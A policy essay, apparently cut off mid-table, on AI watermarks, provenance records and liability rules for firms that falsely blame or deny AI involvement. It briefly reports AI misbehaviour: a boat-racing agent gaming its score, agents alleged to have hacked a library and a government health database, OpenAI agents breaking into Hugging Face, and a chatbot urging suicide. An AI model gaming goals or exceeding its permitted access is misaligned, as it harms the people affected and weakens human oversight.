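Requiring providers to mark AI output has an advantage over requiring creators to disclose AI use, because a provider faces no penalty itself for admitting that its software made an image. An illustrator may want to hide that she used an image generator, but the generator's maker has much less reason to help her hide it.

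The European duties on deployers have two large exceptions. One is for people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many of those who post deepfakes on social media. The other is for text that a human has reviewed before publication, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site that publishes AI articles unread could avoid the label by claiming that an editor had checked each one, so it has a reason to lie about the review rather than about using AI. But an editor who has taken responsibility for an article will find it harder to blame the AI for a mistake.

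### How marks and signed records work

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the output that people do not notice but software can find. In an image, it may be tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it can be a slight preference for certain words. Before choosing each word, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary at random into two halves, then favours one of them. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should come from the favoured halves. If 140 do, this is extremely unlikely to be chance, and anyone with the key can conclude that the model probably wrote the text.

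A provenance record is a statement attached to a file, such as "made with this image generator on this date". The software adds a digital signature, which is a code computed from the file and a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Most large AI companies use a shared standard for these records called C2PA.

A valid mark is good evidence that an AI tool produced or altered a file, but a missing mark is much weaker evidence that none did. The tool may never have added a mark, particularly if users run it on their own computers and can alter it. Taking a screenshot usually removes a signed record, and rewriting a text can remove its watermark.

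Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images are AI-made, and that 300 of those still carry a mark, while none of the human-made images do. Of the 700 unmarked images, 200 are AI-made, so someone who took a missing mark as proof of human work would be wrong about two in seven of them.

Platforms often lose or ignore the marks too. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026 and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable signal that free tools could detect. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), with Instagram labelling the most (14 of 17) and X the fewest (7 of 17). Most of the original signals were gone when the researchers downloaded the posts, so the next person to share a file would often pass it on unmarked.

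Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts, most of them on subjects such as war and elections. On those subjects, only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes had a label from the platform. This estimate is less certain than the result of the upload test, because the researchers had to judge by eye which posts were fake. Missing labels may do more harm as labels become common, since some of the studies they review found that people were more inclined to believe misleading AI content if it had no label.

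### False claims of AI use

Lawmakers designed these measures mainly to catch people who hide their use of AI. Falsely claiming that an AI made something is a different problem. The table compares how well each measure deals with both lies.

| Measure | Someone used AI and denies it | Someone did not use AI and says they did |
|---|---|---|
| Required statement | Works only if hiding is risky enough | Usually goes unchecked, since the rule punishes missing disclosures |
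| Watermark or signed AI record | Works if the mark survives | Casts doubt on the claim if the tool always adds marks, but running human work through an AI tool could add one |
| Signed camera record | Makes a genuine recording easier to confirm, but a camera can also film an AI video on a screen | Helps to refute a claim that the recording is a deepfake |

The lettings manager could exploit the weakness of AI marks. If he obtained the tenant's genuine recording of his remark about single mothers, he could use an AI tool to remove background noise and post the result. The new copy might carry a valid mark showing that an AI had altered it, which would be true but would suggest that the remark was fake. The tenant could respond with her original file, especially if her phone had signed it when she made the recording. Without the original, the mark might harm her more than his unsupported denial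 would.

Signed camera records could also create a problem for honest people. Once many phones sign their recordings, an unsigned recording may look suspicious, even if it came from an old phone or an app removed the signature. California's rule applies to new devices, so it will not help anyone still using an older one in 2028.

False claims of AI use can also come from excessive caution. If a company can be fined for leaving a label off but not for adding one needlessly, it may label everything it publishes "may contain AI". Readers could then not distinguish a company that had used AI for every word from one that had used it only to check spelling. The lettings firm could likewise put "automated decision" on every rejection letter. This would satisfy a rule that only required it to disclose AI use, and would let it blame AI for decisions the manager had made himself.

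## Which liability rules remove the reward for misreporting?

A lettings firm that puts "automated decision" on every rejection letter can blame the software, but this saves it money only if the liability rule makes it owe less when software rejects a tenant than when a manager does.

### Two firms under four rules

Suppose two firms each cause a customer a loss of 100,000. The careful firm and everyone who works for it took all the care the law requires, but the careless firm did not. Each firm can say that either an AI or a human did the harmful act, and the court will believe it. The table shows what each firm would owe under four rules.

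| Rule | Careful firm says AI | Careful firm says human | Careless firm says AI | Careless firm says human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse for autonomous AI, negligence for humans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Strict liability for AI, negligence for humans | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Negligence for both | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Strict liability for both | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

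If the rule excuses firms for harm done by autonomous AI, the careless firm saves 100,000 by falsely blaming one. It would be hard to cancel so large a gain with penalties. Even if an exposed liar had to pay the 100,000 plus a further 50,000, the firm would still gain on average by lying unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. The excuse also protects a careless firm that truthfully blames an AI, so careless firms would have a reason to give their riskiest work to AI.

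Strict liability for AI-caused harm alone instead tempts the careful firm to misreport. It owes nothing if a human caused the harm and 100,000 if an AI did, so it saves 100,000 by hiding its AI. The careless firm owes the same either way. A legislature that adopted this rule to be tough on AI would therefore give careful firms the strongest reason to hide their use of it.

Negligence for both and strict liability for both are involvement-neutral, so neither firm gains by misreporting. Strict liability for both costs the careful firm more. It would also be a drastic change, because English and American law do not generally make a business pay for harm that its staff cause without being careless.

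The figures for negligence assume that the report does not affect how the court judges care. Suppose that customers can prove the firm's carelessness 90% of the time when a human acted, because their lawyers can question that person, but only 50% of the time when an AI acted. The careless firm then owes 90,000 on average if it names a human and 50,000 if it names an AI, so it saves 40,000 by falsely claiming that an AI acted. A careful firm can also gain by misreporting. If jurors who distrust AI wrongly find it careless in 20% of AI cases and 5% of human cases, it saves 15,000 on average by denying that it used AI. Strict liability for both human and AI actions avoids this problem because the court never has to judge care.

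### What California's AB 316 bars

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule, which applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm.

The bill's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or virtual world. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives examples ranging from search engines to the most advanced models. A fixed formula such as Stanford's vaccine ranking might fall outside the definition, but no one could credibly call it autonomous.

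The law firm Baker Botts points out that the ban covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the companies that customise it, build it into a product or use it. A business cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously, even if its supplier told it little about how the model works.

The ban applies whether or not the AI acted autonomously, so a court does not have to determine whether it did, and a firm gains nothing by falsely claiming that it did. The law does not specify who must allege that an AI caused the harm. If the tenant sued over the manager's decision and the lettings firm brought up its software, the firm might argue that the ban did not apply because the tenant had never mentioned an AI. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would allow the excuse in the cases where it was false.

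Defendants can still present evidence on causation, on foreseeability and on the comparative fault of other people or companies.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a later analysis of the bill, illustrates this with an invented company that makes navigation software for self-driving cars and skips several recommended safety checks to save money. One of the cars reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. The company cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company's design or testing was at fault.

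AB 316 therefore does not impose strict liability. In an ordinary negligence claim, it replaces the first rule in the table with something close to negligence for both. A firm has less reason to hide its AI under a negligence rule, though AB 316 does not punish it for doing so.

The exception for comparative fault covers "any other person or entity". An AI is legally neither, but if Delaware carries out its plan for autonomous firms, a Californian defendant might be able to blame such a firm.

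### The arguments for and against the bill

Legislators had little evidence that the excuse was a real threat. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, and the privacy committee doubted that it would work. Both committees cited Air Canada as a company that had tried it, though that was how the tribunal interpreted the airline's argument.

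Supporters wanted to settle the matter before companies could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, compared the excuse to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog. An AI has no bank account or insurance, so a person harmed would get no compensation if only the AI could be blamed. The institute also expected the ban to reduce motions, appeals and disputes over documents, and to encourage early settlements.

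The letter also gives an example of a company treating its product as a speaker in its own right. After a chatbot urged a user to die by suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, reportedly declined to act on the grounds that moderating such conversations would censor the AI's "language and thoughts". A lawyer could plausibly turn this reasoning into a legal defence, although the company did not offer it as one.

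TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the ban would risk creating strict liability because defendants could no longer raise foreseeability, careful design or user error. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, objected that legislators were restricting defences before deciding when anyone should be liable. It predicted less investment and noted that the industry pays more than $20 billion a year in California taxes. That figure indicates how much revenue the state could lose, but it isn't evidence that this bill would cause any loss. The privacy committee replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged, and asked what remedy injured people would have if a company could blame its tool.

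TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also had a narrower concern, that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved. Legislators responded on 2 September 2025 by adding the list of defences that remain available. The Children's Advocacy Institute said this ended the opposition. The bill then passed the Senate by 38 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

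No published decision applying AB 316 is known. The best-known Californian lawsuits about AI harm are against OpenAI, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on 1 December that families were pursuing them in a San Francisco court. In the Raine case, OpenAI blames the user's misuse of ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT's independence, a defense AB 316 allows. The Raines also sued before the law took effect, so its ban on blaming an AI's independence may not apply to their case.

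The Assembly's analysis found that companies facing such suits had instead relied on free speech, on the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, and on gaps in the plaintiff's case. AB 316 leaves all of these arguments available, so it may have little direct effect on the outcome of lawsuits. It could still help plaintiffs in settlement talks, where a company might otherwise use an untested defence to wear down someone who cannot afford a long case.

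### Can the excuse return as "we could not foresee it"?

A firm that cannot argue that "the AI decided" may instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but defendants may present evidence on foreseeability. The final law explicitly allows that evidence, and courts normally follow a law's text over an analysis that contradicts it.

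The argument will often fail anyway because the exact mechanism does not have to be foreseeable, as with the Law Commission's household robot. The navigation company could not have known that a car would speed up at that particular closure, but road closures are common, and a car that mishandles one can obviously injure someone.

The argument also weakens as more systems misbehave. The privacy committee describes a program that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was training early in his career to play a boat-racing game. The program learned that it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. The first developer to see this could fairly call it a surprise. Developers now know that such systems may achieve a goal in ways nobody intended, so a reasonable developer would test for this.

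In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended. Its examples include agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database without human control. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the groups want an injunction, not damages. In this case the plaintiffs, not the companies, emphasise the AI's independence. A company whose agents have already escaped from one test would struggle to argue that a second escape was unforeseeable.

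Some harms will still surprise a careful firm. A court can distinguish these from cases where a firm uses unpredictability as an excuse by asking what a reasonable firm would have tested, monitored or restricted before letting the AI act. Baker Botts expects records of testing, monitoring and human oversight to become more important for this reason. A firm can use them to show that it took care. If its only defense is that the AI was unpredictable, it has admitted to using something it could not predict, and a jury may wonder why it gave the AI so much freedom.

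Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing for unforeseeable harm, whether a person or an AI caused it, so it does not gain by blaming an AI.

### Treating an AI agent like an employee

In the table, everyone at the careful firm took care, but even a well-run firm may employ someone who makes a careless mistake. Because of vicarious liability, the firm would owe 100,000 for the employee's mistake but perhaps nothing for the same mistake by an AI. A rule of "negligence for both" can therefore still reward a firm for blaming AI.

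*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests extending vicarious liability to AI agents, which would remove this difference. A court would ask whether the act would have been careless if an employee had done it. Suppose a firm's accounts clerk or AI agent pays a 100,000 invoice for a client without checking a suspicious change to the supplier's bank details, and the money goes to a fraudster. The firm would be liable to the client for the loss in either case.

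Ordinary agency law does not obviously extend this far. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. An AI is not a legal person and cannot give that agreement. So a legislature would have to create the rule, or a court would have to reason by analogy with employees.

It would also have to decide which of an AI's acts count as the firm's. Employers are generally not liable for what employees do outside the scope of their jobs. The privacy committee asked whether owners of a "rogue" AI would try to argue that it had gone beyond its duties. Kolt describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear whether the user has authorised every profitable tactic or whether some limits are implied.

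If a firm could escape liability by showing that its AI agent had exceeded its instructions, it could still use the AI's autonomy as an excuse. Firms would also have a reason to give vague instructions, as participants did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments when they set a dial to "maximize profit". A better rule would make the firm liable for whatever its agent does while pursuing a task the firm gave it. Employers often have to pay when a salesperson lies to meet a target, even if they have forbidden lying. The usual exception, for employees who act purely for private reasons, would not apply to an AI agent because it has no private life. A firm might deserve an exception if a criminal took control of its agent, provided the firm had secured it properly.

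Setting the standard of care is harder. Suppose an AI that reads medical scans misses fewer tumours overall than radiologists, but misses one that nearly any radiologist would have caught. The hospital could argue that using the AI was the careful choice. Under vicarious liability, it would probably still owe the patient compensation, because a hospital also has to pay for an excellent doctor's one careless mistake. This rule treats humans and AI alike, but the hospital may have to pay for errors it had no practical way to prevent.

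Vicarious liability also does not make the firm liable for every harm. If the clerk would not have been at fault for paying a perfectly forged invoice, the firm is not vicariously liable when the agent pays it. A firm that owes the same whether the clerk or the agent made the payment has no financial reason to misreport which one did.

### Utah's and Colorado's rules

In 2024, Utah adopted a narrower ban than California's. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the illegal statement, did the illegal act or helped with it. The rule applies even if the AI did not act autonomously, so it also rules out the vaguer excuse that AI was somehow involved. But it covers only generative AI, so it would apply to a shop's chatbot that advertised a false discount, but probably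 not to software that only scores tenants.

Colorado's law determines how a court divides fault between a software developer and a deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. It does not create a new right to sue. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers software that materially influences important decisions about individuals, including those on jobs, insurance and housing. The governor signed the law in May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

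The court divides fault according to each party's responsibility. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a law firm's summary, adds that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that would shield either company from the cost of its own discrimination, so a powerful vendor cannot make a small lettings firm pay for a biased product.

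However, dividing fault can reward false claims of AI involvement. Suppose the lettings manager rejects a tenant because of her race and causes her a loss of 100,000. If the firm tells the truth, it owes the whole amount. If it persuades the court that a biased score led to the rejection, the court might put 40% of the fault on the developer, and the firm would owe 60,000. The false claim saves the firm 40,000, less than a complete excuse would. It is also riskier, because the developer has its own lawyers and a strong incentive to prove that the score did not cause the rejection.

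The developer may in turn claim that the firm misused the software. If the firm bought a tool for checking references and used it to rank tenants, the developer could owe nothing. The dispute would then be about the product's intended use, which is easier to settle than how independently the AI acted, because the contract and marketing should describe that use.

If the developer had no money and each company owed only its own share, the tenant would receive just 60,000. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations caused by using the software. The 2026 law does not change the rules on joint liability.

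Colorado's law also gives firms a reason to deny AI involvement. A deployer must tell people that it uses the software. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the software's role within 30 days and, if the person asks, have a human review the decision. A firm can avoid these duties by saying that the manager barely looked at the score. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing, so a firm that lies may lose little if caught.

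The state's draft regulations include a presumption that software materially influenced a decision, which would make false denials harder. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks the state to narrow this presumption and argues that several of the draft's provisions go beyond the law.

| Rule | Where it applies | How it treats "the AI did it" | What a misreport could still gain |
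|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Civil claims over harm from AI | The defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Doubt about whether the firm was careless or could foresee the harm |
| Utah's 2024 act | Breaches of consumer protection law | The business cannot blame generative AI | Doubt about what the business knew, if the offence requires knowledge |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Discrimination in important decisions | The developer may bear part of the fault | A smaller share for the deployer, or fewer duties if it denies using AI |
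| Vicarious liability for AI (proposed) | Careless acts by AI agents | The firm pays as it would for an employee | An argument that the agent went beyond its task |

### Does AI create different risks?

One objection to involvement-neutral rules is that AI poses risks that human employees don't. The Senate committee quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, which considers AI's risks unique in many ways. For instance, changes in the data behind a system can alter how it behaves, and people may struggle to understand why. AI can also do harm on a larger scale, since a flaw in popular screening software could affect every firm that uses it, while a prejudiced manager can reject a few hundred tenants a year.

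A negligence rule can account for much of the difference in risk between AI and human decisions, because it already requires more care when the risk is greater. A lorry driver and a cyclist must both act reasonably, but the driver has to take precautions that the cyclist does not. Similarly, a firm that uses software to assess 100,000 tenants may have to test it for bias far more thoroughly than it would check one manager's decisions.

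When an activity is so dangerous that a negligence rule is not enough, legislators can apply strict liability to the activity. American courts already do this for some dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous work. A law could, for example, make the operator of any vehicle above a certain weight pay for the injuries it causes, whether a person or software was driving. The operator would then have no reason to lie about who was in control.

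This answer does not work for activities that only AI can do, such as running thousands of agents at once at superhuman speed, because there is no human version to treat equally. But strict liability for AI alone would do less harm here, since a firm could not plausibly say that its staff had done the work by hand.

Wrongs that depend on intention are harder to deal with. The privacy committee asks how the law of fraud or deliberate discrimination should apply when an AI causes the harm, but does not answer. If the manager rejects a tenant out of prejudice, the firm may be found to have discriminated deliberately. If the firm falsely blames the software, the tenant may be able to show only that the software disadvantages people like her. Where the law penalises intentional wrongs more heavily, the firm still gains from the false claim. Compensating the tenant equally in both cases would reduce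 that gain, but would not remove it if the court could also punish the firm for the manager's prejudice.

### Would strict liability deter useful AI?

Suppose a careful firm can do a job by hand with a 2% chance of causing 100,000 of harm, or use an AI with a 1% chance. The average harm per job is 2,000 by hand and 1,000 with the AI, and the two methods otherwise cost the same. If strict liability applies only to AI use, the firm pays 1,000 on average when it uses the AI and nothing when it works by hand. It therefore has a reason to work by hand, which is more dangerous, or to use the AI and deny it.

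Strict liability for both would correct this. The firm would pay 2,000 on average if it did the job by hand and 1,000 if it used the AI, so it would choose the AI. It might also stop doing the work if customers would not pay enough to cover the cost. Stopping would be good if the work did more harm than good, but bad if many of its benefits went to people who did not pay for it, as with some medical research.

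If negligence rules applied to both AI and manual work, a careful firm would owe nothing either way, so it could keep working by hand even though the AI is safer. A court could fix this by treating the failure to use a much safer tool as careless. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this may already be possible for professionals.

Insurance can make strict liability easier to bear. A claim for 100,000 might bankrupt a small firm, but if the chance of a claim is 1% per job, an insurer could cover each job for about 1,000 plus its own costs and profit. The insurer could also charge less to firms that test their systems well. Insurance would not remove the extra cost of liability, though. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) warned that even AB 316 could raise insurance costs for public agencies that use AI.

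Insurers also need to estimate the risk, which is difficult for systems that change every few months. If thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. The advocacy groups' complaint cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance therefore works well for wrong payments and rejected tenants, but poorly for the worst disasters.

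### What if the liable firm cannot pay?

An involvement-neutral rule determines what a firm owes, but the victim may not receive the full amount. If the careless firm owes 100,000 and has only 20,000, the customer can collect at most 20,000, whether an AI or a human caused the harm. The rule still removes the reward for lying, but the firm has less reason to be careful because it can lose only 20,000.

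Joint liability can help if another company with money was also at fault. If not, legislators could require insurance, as most places do for drivers. A firm that wanted to let an AI agent handle clients' money might have to buy cover of at least 100,000 first. This would protect its clients and give an insurer a reason to check how the firm used the agent. The requirement would burden small firms, but if a firm cannot afford cover for the harm it may cause, its clients are left to bear the cost.

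The insurance would have to be involvement-neutral too. If a policy covered staff mistakes but excluded AI mistakes, a firm whose AI agent sent 100,000 to a fraudster would be tempted to tell the insurer that a clerk did it. If the policy covered software errors but excluded staff theft, a firm whose clerk stole the money would be tempted to blame the agent. A policy that covered the loss in either case would remove both temptations, though the premium would have to reflect both risks.

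## Who should have to prove what the AI did?

Even if a firm owes the same for an AI's mistake as for a clerk's, the injured person usually has to prove that the firm was careless or that a product was defective. But the firm and its supplier hold most of the evidence, such as the software's settings and any record of who approved the result. The tenant the lettings firm rejected has only a letter and may not know that the firm uses AI.

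Suppose she sues, and the firm replies that its software gave her a low score. She has the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided. The court can order the firm to disclose the software's log. If the firm has no log, the court might have to presume that the manager made the decision unless the firm proves otherwise. If the firm deleted the log, the court might draw an adverse inference, meaning it concludes from the deletion that the log would have helped her.

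### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, uses disclosure and presumptions to help people harmed by defective products. It applies to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still cover older products. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by their defective products.

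A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale affects the product.

Suppose an AI-controlled pump gives a patient far too much insulin. The manufacturer says a nurse at the clinic entered the dose, and the clinic says the software chose it. The patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protect trade secrets, and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

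The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The pump breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the patient proves a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely.

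The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could produce a record showing that the nurse typed in the dose and dismissed a warning. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the pump. This is a narrow form of the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. Member states can exclude this defence for some products.

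A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the cause was software the manufacturer still controlled. The maker of a learning machine like Matthias's lift could not avoid paying for an injury merely because the machine had changed since leaving the factory.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract term to avoid paying the injured person, and it owes no less because somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. The manufacturer therefore benefits from blaming the nurse only if it persuades the court that the pump was not defective or that the defect did not cause the injury.

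### Who cannot use the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. People who lose only money cannot claim either, so the directive would not help the rejected tenant, or Moffatt with his air fare. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

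The possible defendants are mainly manufacturers, component makers and importers, though distributors and online platforms can be liable in some cases. The clinic would be outside the directive unless it had built the pump, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it. This is a large gap, because it is often deployers, such as the clinic and the lettings firm, who say that the AI did it. The patient could still sue the clinic under national law, but might have to prove that it was careless.

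The directive may also not cover harm from AI that a company is still testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so an AI laboratory could use this defence if an unreleased model escaped from a test.

Member states have to pass their own laws to apply the directive, and some may be late. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law.

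### The proposal that covered deployers

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers. A court could have ordered either to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system. If either disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

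The proposal would also have had courts presume that a defendant's fault influenced the AI's output if it probably had. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. If a firm falsely denied using AI, the presumption would therefore not have helped the claimant prove otherwise. Disclosure might have exposed the lie, but if the firm refused to disclose, the court would have presumed only that it had been careless, not that an AI was involved.

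A study for the European Parliament recommended replacing the proposal with rules on software in general, according to the Parliament's history of the bill, *AI liability directive*. Under such rules, a defendant would have had less to gain by arguing that its program was not AI. But the Parliament's internal market committee thought the proposal was premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. That December, the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, thought the vote had probably ended the proposal for good.

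The argument resumed in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law, and that one of them wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act lets authorities fine companies, but a fine does not compensate the person harmed.

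### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. These duties have not begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless.

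The logs may not show whether a person or the AI made a decision. According to the rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system. Only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must record who verified the result. A hiring system's log could show that the system gave an applicant 42 out of 100, but not whether a recruiter looked at the application.

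Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years from when they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The final limit is normally ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A company could therefore lawfully delete its logs well before a claim arrives. The Act requires providers to show their logs to the authorities on request, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. This doesn't directly help an injured person, who would have to ask a court for the logs.

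### Lost records in American courts

In American federal courts, the consequences of losing electronic records depend largely on intent. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has applied when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can do what is necessary to repair the harm. But the court can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

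*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that several federal appeals courts used to allow an adverse inference for mere carelessness. Now even gross negligence is not enough, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland confirmed in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc* (2023). According to the rule's official note, reproduced by the blog e-Discovery Team, one practical reason for the change was that companies, fearing severe sanctions, had spent too much effort and money on keeping records.

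Suppose the lettings firm's software deletes its logs every 30 days, and the tenant threatens to sue on day 10. If the manager forgets to switch off the deletion, the court might let the tenant tell the jury that the log was lost. It could not instruct the jury to assume that the log would have helped her unless she showed that he left the deletion running on purpose. If she complains only on day 40, the firm has probably broken no duty under this rule, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the log was deleted. The rule also doesn't cover a log that the firm never created.

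The 2015 change does not apply to physical evidence. A firm that carelessly loses a paper approval form could therefore face a harsher inference in some courts than one that carelessly deletes the same approval from a computer.

### Which records would show who decided?

No single record can distinguish an AI's decision from a person's. A log may accurately show that a manager clicked "approve" without showing whether he studied the application for an hour or approved fifty AI scores in a minute. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart is not enough to prove human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person has authority to decide, and what should make them intervene.

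| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, with times | What the AI recommended, and when | The firm runs the software several times and keeps only the result it wants |
| Software version and settings | Who chose the pass mark, and whether the result is repeatable | The firm changes the settings afterwards |
| Approval record | Who reviewed the result and how long they spent | A reviewer approves everything, or a colleague uses their account |
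| History of overrides | Whether reviewers ever departed from the AI's advice | Reviewers override unimportant cases to look independent |
| Emails and messages | Reasons for the decision, or a decision made before the AI ran | People discuss the real reason in person |

The order of events can show whether the software influenced a decision. If the manager emailed a colleague at 10:02 that he would not let the flat to a single mother, and the software scored her application at 10:40, the score cannot have caused his decision. But if the firm disclosed only the software's log, it would seem to support the firm's story that the score led to the refusal.

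A firm can make its logs harder to alter by adding a code to each entry, computed from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes every code after it, so anyone outside the firm who holds a copy of a later code could detect the change. But the codes protect only what went into the log. They would still match if the manager recorded a false reason at the time or never recorded the real one.

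A supplier's copies of the records can help check a firm's claim that it never used the software, because the supplier may have a log of every score. But the supplier has its own interest and may prefer to disclose records that blame the firm.

### Presuming against the party without records

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that producers should build logging into new technology where this was proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove, according to a report by Out-Law. The producer or operator could rebut the presumption.

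Such a rule could work against both kinds of lie. Suppose the law required the lettings firm to record the software's score and the manager's decision for every rejection. If the firm blamed the software but could not produce a score, the court would presume that the manager had made the decision. If the firm said the manager had decided but had no record of it, the court would presume that the software had made it.

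When a record is missing, the presumption has to go against the firm's account, whether the firm blames the AI or a person. If a missing record always meant that the AI had decided, a firm would delete its records whenever blaming the AI was cheaper. Under a rule like Colorado's, for example, deleting them could reduce what the firm owed from 100,000 to 60,000.

Firms should also have to keep records whether or not they use AI. Otherwise, a firm that falsely denied using AI could say that it had no logs because it had nothing to log. Requiring a short record of how the firm reached each important decision would avoid this problem.

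A presumption makes destroying records less profitable, but may not make it unprofitable. In the table, the tenant has lost 100,000 and the missing record would have shown whether the firm was at fault. Without the record or a presumption, she has a 30% chance of winning if the firm was at fault and a 10% chance if it was not. With a presumption, a firm at fault rebuts it 20% of the time and a blameless firm 60% of the time. The figures are the average amounts each firm would owe.

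| | Firm produces the record | Record is missing, no presumption | Record is missing, with presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
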